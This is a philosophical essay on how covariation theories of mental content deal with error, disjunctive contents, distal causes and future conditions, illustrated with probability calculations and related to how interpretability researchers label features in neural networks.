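# How covariation theories of mental content handle distal, future and permanent conditions, and what they imply for learned network features

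## What it means for an internal state to covary with what it represents

Covariation theories of mental content are philosophical theories of why a state inside a thinking system is about one thing and not another. They start from the idea that a state is about what it reliably varies with. For example, if a certain group of neurons fires when a dog is near and not otherwise, the firing represents dogs. An *internal state* is any condition inside a system that might represent something, such as a pattern of firing in a brain or the list of numbers (the activation vector) that one layer of an artificial neural network computes from an input. The *content* of a state is what it represents, and so what makes the state correct or incorrect. *Covariation* is statistical or lawful dependence between an internal state and a condition, whether or not one causes the other.

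On one reading, John Locke already held such a view in the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern versions to Dennis Stampe's work (1977), Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987). Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often reason in the same way when they find that activity in part of a system rises in the presence of faces and conclude that the activity represents faces. This reasoning works well enough when the thing represented is nearby, exists now and is sometimes absent, but much of what we think about fails to meet at least one of those conditions.

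### Natural meaning and the possibility of error

The philosopher Paul Grice separated two senses of "mean" in 1957. In the first, *natural meaning*, one thing depends on another and so is a sign of it. Smoke means fire, and spots mean measles. Natural meaning cannot be false. If a patient named Colleen has spots but not measles, her spots do not mean measles. In the second sense, the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that Colleen has measles whether or not she has them.

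Thoughts, like sentences, can be false. A person can think that a dog is in the garden when the animal is a fox. But sentences get their meaning from the conventions and intentions of speakers, and explaining the meaning of thoughts in the same way would be circular, because intentions themselves have content. A covariation theorist therefore has to start from the kind of dependence that links smoke to fire and explain how a state based on it can be false, without appealing to meaning or intention.

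Cummins (1989) uses an imaginary machine called LOCKE to show how hard it is for a covariation theory to account for error. A camera feeds a device that punches patterns of holes into cards, and a pattern represents cats if it occurs "when, only when, and because" the machine faces a cat. Suppose the machine faces a cat and punches what we took to be its dog pattern. That pattern then doesn't occur only in front of dogs, so by the definition it never represented dogs, and the machine has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent mistake, so the definition makes error impossible.

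A natural repair is to ask what the pattern would covary with if the machine were working properly in ideal circumstances. Cummins thinks this fails too, because many errors occur even when a system is working properly. People who look into an Ames room, a distorted room built to look square, misjudge the heights of the people inside because normal vision treats the corners as right angles. He also objects that the ideal circumstances for recognising a cat would include correct background knowledge of how cats look, and since that knowledge itself has content, the explanation is circular. This second objection assumes that perception is inference from stored knowledge, as Cummins's computationalist opponents believed. Anyone who rejects that assumption avoids the circularity but still has to explain what "ideal" means.

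### Dretske's, Fodor's and the comparative rules

Let S stand for the occurrence of an internal state and X for some condition in the world. Dretske's definition of 1981 has two clauses. S carries the information that X if

P(X | S) = 1 and P(X) < 1.

The condition is certain given the state, and was not certain before. The second requirement is there because a signal cannot remove uncertainty that never existed. (Dretske makes both probabilities relative to what the receiver already knows, which makes no difference here.)

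A probability of 1 is a strict requirement. Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation* that if a person sometimes mistakes horses for cows, the state we would like to call the cow state carries only the information that a cow or a horse is present. Dretske accepted this. He regarded information as the raw material of content, which a further process had to turn into something that can be wrong. One might relax the requirement to a high probability, but Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality* that nobody has a principled reason to set the threshold at 0.95 rather than 0.949.

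Fodor used laws instead of probabilities, holding that S represents X only if it is a law that Xs cause S. Laws connect properties, so a law can hold even when a property it connects has no instances. For example, a law might link unicorns to unicorn thoughts in a world without unicorns, and no count of actual encounters could yield that link.

Other theorists compare the candidate conditions and say that a state represents the one with the strongest dependence between it and the state. Dan Lloyd's rule, which he combines with further conditions, picks the condition that is most probable given the state. Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), which covers only concepts of natural kinds such as dogs or gold, uses the probability of the state given the kind. On this theory, a state refers to the kind whose members cause it in the largest share of encounters with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of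 Philosophy illustrates Rupert's rule with an invented example in which an organism meets three kinds of thing on thirteen occasions. The encounters below come from the encyclopedia, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Kind | Encounters | Times S occurs | P(S given kind) | P(kind given S) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
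| K2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

S refers to K2 under Rupert's rule. Lloyd ranks the kinds by their probability given S, and on that ranking S refers to K1, only because the organism meets K1 more often. Under Dretske's definition, S carries no information about the kinds. Only "K1 or K2 or K3" has a probability of 1 given S, and that was already certain before S occurred if the organism never meets anything else.

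*Mutual information*, in the last column, is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. In symbols,

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X),

where H(S), the uncertainty about S, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values of S, and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Take K2. The state occurs in 8 of 13 encounters, which makes the initial uncertainty 0.96 bits. In the three encounters with K2 the state always occurs, so no uncertainty remains. In the other ten it occurs five times, which is as uncertain as a coin toss: 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 10/13 × 1 = 0.77 bits, and the mutual information is 0.96 − 0.77 = 0.19 bits. Two independent variables have a mutual information of zero.

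Under Marius Usher's rule (2001), a state represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, with likelihood measured by mutual information. Chris Eliasmith's rule is similar and takes the content to be the set of causes on which the state has the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions. In the table, K3's mutual information with S is almost as high as K2's because S is usually absent when K3 is present, and a reliable absence is informative too. A theorist who ranks candidates by mutual information alone must therefore add that the state makes its content more probable.

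The rules also differ over causation. A barometer reading covaries with the coming storm although neither causes the other, since falling air pressure causes both. The reading could represent the storm on a merely statistical version, but not on a causal one, where only things that can cause a state are candidates for its content. Lloyd's version is statistical. Aizawa (1994) explains in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* that Lloyd treats the probabilities as constituting the dependence, whereas Fodor appeals directly to causal laws. But probabilistic dependence is symmetric, so if smoke raises the probability of fire, then fire raises the probability of smoke. Representation is not symmetric, since a name represents a person but the person does not represent the name. Lloyd therefore has to add a condition to give the relation a direction. Roche and Sober study a mixed family,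 in which causation determines which conditions are candidates and probability alone determines which candidate is represented.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose dogs trigger a state S, and foxes at dusk sometimes trigger it too. We want to count the fox cases as errors, but then we have to explain why S means *dog* and not *dog or fox*, which would make them correct. Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

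Each comparative rule needs a restriction on the candidate conditions that does not come from the probabilities. Something is always at least as likely to be a dog or a fox as to be a dog, so ranking conditions by their probability given the state favours the disjunction. Lloyd avoids this by admitting only "natural" events as candidates. Ranking by the probability of the state given the condition can favour *dog* instead. If dogs trigger S in 90% of encounters and foxes in 10%, and the two are equally common, then the class of dogs and foxes together triggers it in only 50%, so *dog* ranks higher. But this ranking also favours ever narrower conditions. A dog in full daylight three metres away might trigger S in 99% of encounters, and would then rank above *dog*. Rupert blocks this by admitting only natural kinds.

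The problem also arises without mistaken belief. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that they need not believe anything false. A theorist must still explain why the thought is about dogs rather than the question.

In 1981 Dretske replied by restricting the probabilities to a learning period. While a child is learning, a teacher ensures that only dogs trigger S, so the probability of a dog given S is 1. Once learning ends, the content stays fixed, and a fox that later triggers S causes an error. Fodor objected that learning has no principled end and, more seriously, that a fox would have triggered S if the child had met one at dusk on the last day of lessons. The child may just as well have acquired a state that represents dogs or foxes, and saying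 it represents only dogs because the teacher meant dogs relies on an intention again. The first objection is much weaker for artificial networks, since training usually stops at a known step and the connections are then frozen. The second still applies, because every training set omits cases that would have activated the same state.

In 1988 Dretske changed the account to appeal to function, meaning what had actually made the learner's behaviour succeed. In Rupert's example, fetching a milking stool succeeded because of cows, even if horses would also have triggered the state that led to it.

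Fodor's own solution is *asymmetric dependence*. S means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. Whatever else causes S does so only because Xs do, while Xs would go on causing S even if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

Foxes trigger the dog state only because they look like dogs and dogs trigger it. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes did not. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier.

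The standard objection, from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that a microelectrode in the right place would trigger S whether or not dogs did. If nearly every brain state has such a cause, then almost none meets the second condition. A related worry is where the asymmetry comes from. A brain state has many possible physical causes, and the obvious reason why foxes would produce it only because dogs do is that it already means *dog*. Fodor's conditions may therefore describe the structure of a meaningful state correctly but presuppose its meaning.

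### Features, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers treat as a single thing with a meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use the word both for something inside the network and for what that thing stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Here it means only the thing inside the network. Many researchers think that a feature is usually spread over many units and is one of a large number of nearly perpendicular directions in the same space.

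A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the input is in French, that layer contains information about the input's language in a form that such a model can extract.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers inspect the directions afterwards and treat each as a candidate feature, without picking a variable beforehand. Their choice of settings affects how many features they find and how fine-grained these are, a complication known as feature splitting.

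An *intervention* is an experimental change to a network's activations to see what changes downstream. Researchers may delete a feature, copy activations from one run into another, or add a direction to steer the output. Interventions provide a real example of the microelectrode case in the objection to Fodor, because they can activate a feature without its usual causes.

Researchers commonly name a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. If most of them are pictures of dogs, they label the feature "dog". This judges covariation in one direction only, by estimating how probable a dog is given that the feature is strongly active, which is the quantity in Lloyd's ranking. It doesn't estimate how often dogs activate the feature, which is the quantity in Rupert's, and the table above shows that the two can favour different contents. If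 the inputs also include a few foxes, the label "dog" classes them as errors, but nothing in the collection justifies choosing that label over "dog or fox".

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, large networks with different designs and training data come to sort inputs in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence comes from testing whether two inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in another. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that such agreement cannot show why a state has one content and not another, because two networks could agree perfectly and both group horses in fog with dogs. They also cite a finding by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations multiply as networks grow, and that much of the reported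 agreement disappears after correcting for this.

### Information, usability and use

Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists often misunderstand one another here because they require different things of a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration across the three fields, sorts these requirements into three levels.

At Level 1, covariation is enough for representation, so a state represents whatever it carries information about. Any non-constant function of the data therefore represents something, and so does a heart rate that rises with excitement. A state can also represent several things at once. A neuron in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. Level 1 also does not account for error. A person who puts on prism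 glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's position as before.

Level 2 requires that the information bear on the system's goals and be in a format the system could use. The retina carries information about which object is in view, but a simple linear decoder can extract it only from later stages of vision. A successful probe is evidence at this level. Level 2 also makes error possible. Suppose that a brain region responds equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1 it represents "face or face-like outlet". At Level 2, if its task is to find people, its responses to outlets are mistakes. But the scientist specifies the task and chooses the decoder, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 cannot settle disputes about either.

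At Level 3, a state counts only if it affects what the system does. Stimulating the motion-sensitive area MT changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. This is much stronger evidence that activity in MT represents motion for the monkey than a correlation would be. For a language model, the corresponding evidence is an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way. But showing that a system uses a state may not settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that activity in the frog's optic tectum drives its snapping at prey, and they still disagree about what that activity represents.

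### Distal, future and permanent conditions

A state can respond to a dog or fox that is present, but distance already makes it harder to explain what the state represents. When a person sees a dog across a park, light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes a brain state. Since the dog affects the brain only through the retina, the state covaries with the retinal pattern at least as closely as with the dog. Yet the thought is about the dog, and philosophers call the difficulty of explaining this the distality problem.

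Suppose a bell has always sounded ten seconds before a dog is fed, and a state arises in the dog's brain between the bell and the food. If the state represents the coming food, it represents something that has not happened yet. No future event can cause a present state, so Roche and Sober exclude propositions about the future from the start as contents of perceptual belief. A theorist who requires only a statistical correlation may admit the food as a candidate, but must then explain why the content is not the bell, which the state follows more reliably.

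The last case is a condition that never changes. Human vision works out the shapes of moving objects as if bodies stayed rigid when they move, and Cummins observes that it would constantly make mistakes if they generally did not. Suppose that bodies always stay rigid. The probability of rigidity is then 1 both before and after any state of the visual system occurs, so the mutual information between rigidity and every internal state is zero. Dretske's second clause also prevents any state from carrying the information that bodies are rigid. Removing the clause would not help, because every state of every system, including a thermostat, would then carry that information.

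## Distal states and the choice of a link in the causal chain

When a person sees a dog across a park, light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, which leads to a brain state. The dog is a *distal* cause of that state because it lies far back in the causal chain, while the light and the retinal pattern are *proximal* causes. The distality problem arises because the brain state covaries with the proximal causes at least as closely as with the dog.

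### Why the nearer link covaries more strongly

Take a short chain in which a dog causes a retinal pattern and the pattern causes an internal state S. If the dog affects S only through the pattern, then once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a dog tells us nothing more about S. The pattern *screens off* the dog from the state:

P(S | pattern and dog) = P(S | pattern)

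P(S | no pattern, and dog) = P(S | no pattern)

Suppose that S occurs in 90% of cases with the pattern and 5% without it, and that the pattern occurs in 80% of cases with a dog and 10% without one. Then

P(S | dog) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

This is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.05, so it reaches its maximum of 0.9 only if dogs always produce the pattern.

The *data processing inequality* extends the point to mutual information. If the pattern screens off the dog from S, then

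I(S; dog) ≤ I(S; pattern).

The proof counts what the dog and the pattern together tell us about S in two ways. We can start with the pattern and add whatever the dog tells us once we know the pattern, or start with the dog and add whatever the pattern then tells us:

I(S; pattern) + I(S; dog | pattern) = I(S; dog) + I(S; pattern | dog).

Screening off makes the second term on the left zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S; dog) cannot exceed I(S; pattern). If dogs are present half the time, S carries 0.62 bits of information about the pattern and 0.28 bits about the dog.

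All this holds only if the dog affects S by a single route. If the dog also affects S by barking, the retinal pattern alone no longer screens off the dog from S, and S may covary more strongly with the dog than with the pattern. But the states of the eye and the ear together will still screen off the dog.

### How a common condition can beat a nearer one

A rule that selects the condition on which S is most probable, as Rupert's does for natural kinds, therefore selects the retinal pattern (0.9, against 0.73 for the dog). Lloyd's ranking uses the probability of the condition given S, and it can select the dog, depending on how common dogs are. If dogs are present 95% of the time, the overall probability of S is 0.95 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.135 = 0.700, and the probability of a dog given S is 0.6935 / 0.700 = 0.990. The table gives the corresponding figures for the pattern, and for a place where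 dogs are present half the time.

| | Dog, present 95% of the time | Pattern, same place | Dog, present 50% of the time | Pattern, same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.950 | 0.765 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Probability given S | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| Increase | 0.040 | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Probability of S given the condition | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.730 | 0.900 |
| Mutual information with S (bits) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

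Where dogs are present 95% of the time, the probability of a dog given S is 0.990, slightly higher than the pattern's 0.983. But the dog's probability was already 0.950 without S, which raised it by only 0.040 while raising the pattern's by 0.218. With these figures, the rule selects the dog only where dogs are present more than 90% of the time, which is true of few places. Where they are present half the time, it selects the pattern, 0.936 to 0.844. The rule gets the first case right because it favours conditions that nearly always hold, and it would rank a condition that always held above both the dog and the pattern.

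The rule can select a distal condition even when that condition is not nearly constant. Roche and Sober construct a case in which it selects one that holds only about a quarter of the time, but the nearer link holds even less often, 15% of the time. They also prove that, in a chain of this kind, S raises the probability of the nearer link by more than that of the farther one. So the farther link can be more probable given S only if it was more probable beforehand, by a wider margin.

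Basing content on how common things are has odd consequences. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate them in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* with the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Predators that have learned to avoid bees also avoid droneflies. Suppose that either insect triggers the predator's avoidance state in 60% of encounters, and that six in ten of these insects are droneflies. The state then occurs more often in front of a fly than a bee, so Lloyd's ranking puts the fly first. But the predator's caution makes sense only if the state represents something that stings. On this approach, we could also change what the state represents by killing bees, without changing the predator.

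### Roche and Sober's result

Roche and Sober ask whether any rule that uses only probabilities to choose among a state's causes can handle both the distality problem and the disjunction problem. They consider a causal chain with a further link at the far end. For example, an open gate lets in a dog, the dog causes a retinal pattern, and the pattern causes the state. Each link raises the probability of the later links and screens them off from the earlier ones.

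Their test is easy to pass because a rule has to give the right answer on only one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. A rule handles the distality problem if it selects the dog and rejects both the gate and the pattern on at least one assignment. It handles the disjunction problem if it selects *dog* and rejects both *fox* and *dog or fox* on at least one assignment where S sometimes occurs with each animal. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a rule, but a rule that fails cannot give the right answer in any case of that kind.

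| Rule | S represents X if and only if | Handles disjunction | Handles distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | X has a probability of 1 given S | No | No |
| T2 | S has a probability of 1 given X | Yes | No |
| T3, T4 | X and S raise each other's probability | Yes | No |
| T5 | X is more probable given S than any rival is | No | Yes |
| T6 | S is more probable given X than given any rival | Yes | No |
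| T7 | S raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Yes | No |
| T8 | X raises the probability of S more than any rival does | Yes | No |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, and Roche and Sober count them as one rule. They count T6 and T8 as two rules, although T8 ranks conditions in the same order as T6 because it subtracts the overall probability of S from every score. Counting T6 and T8 separately changes the number of rules but not Roche and Sober's conclusion.

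T5, the general form of Lloyd's ranking, is the only rule that can single out the dog in the causal chain. T1 can select the dog only if it also selects the retinal pattern, and T3 selects every link because every link raises the probability of S. T2 never selects the dog, because S is always less probable given the dog than given the pattern. T6 and T8 select the pattern for the same reason, and T7 selects it because S raises its probability most. T5 and T1 both fail on disjunction. T5 fails because *dog or fox* is always more probable given S than *dog* is, and T1 fails because *dog* cannot have a probability of 1 given S if foxes sometimes trigger S too.

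T3 and T7 pass the disjunction test only in a special case. In Roche and Sober's example, S raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers that of *X or Y* from 0.824 to 0.608. This requires Y to be common and to trigger S less often than average. The original disjunction problem, however, concerned foxes that make the dog state more likely. Since nothing is both a dog and a fox, the amount by which S raises the probability of *dog or fox* is the sum of the amounts for *dog* and *fox*. If both are positive, T7 selects the disjunction and T3 selects all three candidates.

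Combining the rules does not help. Roche and Sober form 120 hybrids that require X to satisfy every one of two or more rules, and another 120 that require it to satisfy at least one. The stricter hybrids inherit the failures of their component rules. Those that include T5 can never select *dog* over *dog or fox*, and those that include T2, T6, T7 or T8 can never select the dog from the causal chain. The only other combination, T1 with T3, fails on disjunction because of T1. The more lenient hybrids admit too much. Those that include T5 admit *dog or fox*, and those that include T3, T6, T7 or T8 admit the retinal pattern. The only other combination, T1 with T2, can admit the dog only through T1, which also admits the pattern. None of the eight rules or 240 hybrids handles both problems at once, a task Roche and Sober call the hard problem.

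They then try other measures of dependence. The ordinary correlation coefficient favours the retinal pattern. So does a rule that first uses mutual information to choose between *dog or no dog* and *pattern or no pattern*, because the data processing inequality ensures that *pattern or no pattern* scores at least as high. They see some promise in changing how a rule measures the support that S gives to a condition. T7 uses the simple increase in probability, but their proof covers any measure that satisfies a principle called the Weak Law of Likelihood. The principle requires S to support one condition more than another if S is more probable given the first than given the second, and less probable in the absence of the first than in the absence of the second. The nearer link in the chain always meets both requirements, so S supports it more than the more distant link on any such measure.

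Some measures violate this principle, and Roche and Sober find one that handles both problems. Their rule T11 gives each condition the score

P(X | S)² − P(X)²

and selects the condition with the highest. In their example the distal condition scores 0.393, the nearer link 0.377 and the farther one 0.277. They do not think that T11 is the right theory, and they ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them. It also fails on disjunction as soon as both animals raise the probability of S. But it shows that their negative result does not extend to every possible rule.

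T11's promise looks slight once we factor its score into the increase in probability, which is T7's score, and P(X | S) + P(X). The second factor is larger for conditions that are common anyway, and this advantage explains T11's success with the chain, as it does T5's. In the dog example, T11 selects the retinal pattern whether dogs are present 95% of the time or half the time.

### Restricting the candidates

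Another option is to keep the ranking but remove the retinal pattern from the list of candidates. Artiga and Sebastián examine this option using the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Suppose a group of neurons there fires strongly when a face is in view, and a face is the likeliest thing to be in view when the group fires. Most neuroscientists would conclude that the group represents faces. But certain neurons in the thalamus, which lies earlier on the path from the eye, are also active whenever a face is in view, and the face neurons will normally depend more strongly on these thalamic neurons than on faces. A rule that selects the strongest dependence therefore implies that the face area represents activity in the thalamus.

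Artiga and Sebastián assert this stronger dependence without proving it, and Roche and Sober's theorem proves it for chains that meet its conditions. The theorem also applies to Usher's rule, which requires S to be more probable given the content than given any rival condition, and the content to be more probable given S than given any other state of the system. The second requirement cannot make the face the content of S, because the first already rules it out.

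Eliasmith proposes to exclude a condition if a computation inside the system explains its dependence on the state. That would remove the thalamus from the list. Artiga and Sebastián object that many theorists define computations as operations on representations, so we would need to know which states are representations before we could apply the exclusion. The exclusion also fails to remove the light that reaches the eye, or descriptions such as *face-looking thing*. And it removes too much, since some brain states represent other states of the brain or body.

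Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar problem. If photons and types of neural activity count as natural kinds, the restriction does not rule them out as contents, and if they do not count, it implies that nobody can have a concept of them. Rupert counts as natural any kind that is useful to a successful science, provided the science does not itself deal in content, so his restriction probably does not rule them out.

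Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory of content needs the notion of function, meaning what evolution, learning or training favoured a state for doing. A state might covary most closely with a retinal pattern but have the function of representing a face. They add that if contents are distal while the strongest correlations are with proximal conditions, it is unclear what correlation contributes to content. This goes a little too far, since correlation might still determine which conditions are candidates for a state's content. They acknowledge that someone has to show how function picks out the right link.

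### Many routes to one object

Appealing to function does not automatically settle which link in the causal chain a state represents. In 1986 Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which guide them down to the oxygen-free sediment in which they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upward, where they die. The bacteria have made an error if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but the magnetosomes have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution gives us no reason to prefer either description, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

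Dretske thought that an internal state could indicate a distal object, rather than a proximal stimulus, if the object could produce the state by more than one route. Suppose an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same internal state. The state often occurs without the retinal pattern and often without the sound, so it indicates neither. It indicates the snake, which is common to both routes. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, defends this proposal and points out that the two routes may also lie within a single sense, as in *perceptual constancy*. For example, a sheet of paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, although very different amounts of light reach the eye.

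The objection is that the state might represent a disjunction of the routes. Suppose a dog produces a certain retinal pattern 80% of the time and a certain sound pattern 80% of the time, and each pattern occurs 10% of the time when no dog is present. Suppose also that either pattern always triggers S, and nothing else does. If dogs are present half the time, and the two patterns are independent given the presence or absence of a dog, the probability of a dog given S is 0.83, while that of each pattern is 0.78. The dog is therefore more probable given S than either pattern, although its unconditional probability is only slightly higher than theirs. But the probability of *one pattern or the other* given S is 1. Roche and Sober raise the same difficulty for the suggestion that a state could represent a dog, rather than a retinal state, because the dog causes different retinal states on different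 occasions.

Dretske answered that some animals can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A kangaroo rat that knows rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise their smell too. No fixed list of stimuli then describes what triggers the state throughout the animal's life, though the distal cause is still the snake. But the list is finite at any given moment, and a critic can say that the state represents whatever is on it then. Requiring this capacity to learn also seems to deny determinate contents to innate perceptual systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

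Garson thinks Dretske should have said that the state never represents a list of stimuli, even at a single moment, because the mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the animal's learning recruits, not to any particular list. This answers the objection about particular moments, but "whatever stimuli learning recruits" still describes something proximal. To conclude that the state represents the snake, Garson has to rely on the fact that learning recruits those stimuli because they are signs of snakes.

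### The asymmetry between means and end

Karen Neander's theory of sensory content relies on this kind of "because". She holds that a sensory state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. For example, toads have a type of brain cell, T5(2), that responds to small, elongated objects moving in the direction of their length, as worms do. Evolution favoured this response to the objects. It also favoured the response to the retinal patterns they cause, because toads could only respond to the objects by responding to the patterns. Responding to the patterns was the means and responding to the objects was the end, so Neander takes the content to be the object.

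Garson restates this asymmetry by saying that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the pattern. That is true if effects carry information about their causes but not vice versa, and Neander defines information causally. A purely statistical theory cannot support this asymmetry, because statistical dependence is symmetric.

The weakness of Neander's rule is that it may select a cause more distant than the perceived object. Garson describes a counterexample from Schulte's *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018). Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap only at the red ones because toads need potassium. Responding to the redness was a means of responding to the potassium, so on Neander's rule the toad's visual state represents potassium. Yet Neander insists that sensory states of this kind represent visible surface properties.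 Garson replies that this is a different problem, because the redness and the potassium belong to the same insect, and the distality problem concerns which object a state represents. He is right about this example, but the rule also selects the wrong object in other cases. If an animal evolved to flee at the sight of smoke because smoke comes from fire, responding to the smoke was a means of responding to the fire. The rule then implies that the animal's visual state represents the fire, even when a hill hides it.

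Neander also requires that the represented property be among the causes of the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson (2021) objects that vision estimates distance partly from cues that have only a statistical connection with distance. If he is right, the causal requirement excludes some ordinary perceptual contents.

### Constancy and its mechanisms

Schulte keeps Neander's idea of a function to respond but replaces her asymmetry with perceptual constancy. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Schulte's example of an object one centimetre high moving past a toad. The object's retinal image is 2 degrees high at a distance and 32 degrees high close up, but the T5(2) cells respond in the same way to both. The object is present whenever the cells respond normally, but no single type of retinal pattern is, so Schulte takes the cells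 to have the function of responding to the object and not to any particular pattern.

Schulte adds two conditions. To exclude a long disjunction of retinal patterns, he requires the content to be the most natural normal cause of the state, meaning the least disjunctive. Where two causes are equally natural, as redness and potassium are, the content is the more immediate one. Garson finds the naturalness condition ad hoc, since nothing in the rest of the theory explains why content should avoid disjunctions. He also regards the appeal to constancy as a special case of Dretske's many routes. All the usual examples of constancy involve one sense, and Schulte gives no reason for leaving out states that we can detect through several senses. Schulte could answer that he set out to explain only sensory perception, but this would excuse only the restriction to one sense, not the naturalness condition.

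Balthazar objects that constancy does not remove every common proximal cause. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on the illumination and on the surface's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects. Under an illumination of 6 units, a white surface with a reflectance of 1 sends 6 units to the eye, and a grey surface beside it with a reflectance of 0.5 sends 3. Under an illumination of 3 units, they send 3 and 1.5. A simple constancy mechanism could treat the brightest region in view as white and classify the others by comparison, so it would respond to the white surface in the same way both times. Being the brightest region is a property of the light at the eye, and it is present every time this mechanism correctly detects white.

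Uneven lighting shows whether the state follows the white surface or the brightest region. If 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, they reflect 3 and 4.5 units to the eye, and the mechanism classifies the grey surface as white. The state therefore follows the brightest region. Real visual systems use much more complicated features of the light, but the data processing inequality applies to them as well. All the light patterns that lead a mechanism to the same output share at least the property of producing that output, so there is always some proximal property that the state follows at least as closely as the distal one.

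Schulte must therefore rely on naturalness to exclude "brightest region in view", and Balthazar doubts that naturalness can exclude it. The property is relational, but it is not obviously disjunctive, and some relations, such as distance in space, are as natural as any property. The colours of surfaces also involve relations, since an electron in a surface absorbs light only when the light's energy matches the gap between two energy levels. A defender of Schulte might say that a surface keeps its reflectance whatever is next to it, whereas which region is brightest depends on the rest of the scene. This difference may well be a reason to prefer the surface, but it concerns the two properties, not how closely the state covaries with either.

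## How a present state can be connected with a future one

A distal object is one of the causes of a thought about it, but tomorrow's rain is not a cause of today's thought about it. People still expect rain, and dogs seem to expect food, so a covariation theory has to explain how a present state can be connected with something that has not happened yet.

### The causal argument against future contents

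Causal theories seem to rule out such a connection:

1. A state can represent a condition only if that condition can cause states of its type.
2. No future condition can cause a present state.
3. Therefore, no present state can represent a future condition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories begin from the idea in the first premise. The premise refers to types of state to allow for error, since a fox can cause a state of a type that dogs cause on other occasions. Referring to types doesn't help with the future, because rain never causes a state that comes before it. Fodor's laws can cover things that don't exist, but they don't help here either, because no law makes later rain cause earlier thoughts.

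This is why Roche and Sober exclude future contents for perceptual beliefs. They also exclude the proposition that the belief itself is occurring, since that could not cause the belief either. They treat the extension of causal theories to other beliefs as a separate question. The exclusion matters little for a belief such as "that's a dog", but a general theory of belief has to cover beliefs about the future. Esfandyari (2024), in *Causal Theories of Content in the Philosophy of Mind*, lists these beliefs among the main failures of both Fodor's and Dretske's theories, along with logical concepts and concepts of things that don't exist.

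Few philosophers would give up the second premise. Goals are only apparent exceptions. A thirsty person walks to the tap because of her present desire rather than the water she is about to drink, since she would walk there even if the tap turned out to be dry. Roche and Sober say they don't assume that causes always precede their effects, but their exclusion of future contents still requires that later events never cause earlier beliefs.

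### Two effects of one cause

The first premise is false if content requires only statistical dependence. Afternoon clouds carry information about evening rain because both depend on earlier weather. Esfandyari points out that Dretske's notion of indication allows such cases.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, contrasts a barometer with tea leaves. The barometer depends on present atmospheric conditions and so, indirectly, on the coming weather. Information requires a lawful connection, so a fortune-teller who correctly describes someone's future from tea leaves has received no information about it unless the arrangement of the leaves somehow depends on what that person will do. In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske also counts train timetables among the things that contain information. The railway's plans lead to both the timetable and the train's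 arrival at six months later, so the two are connected even though the arrival does not cause the timetable.

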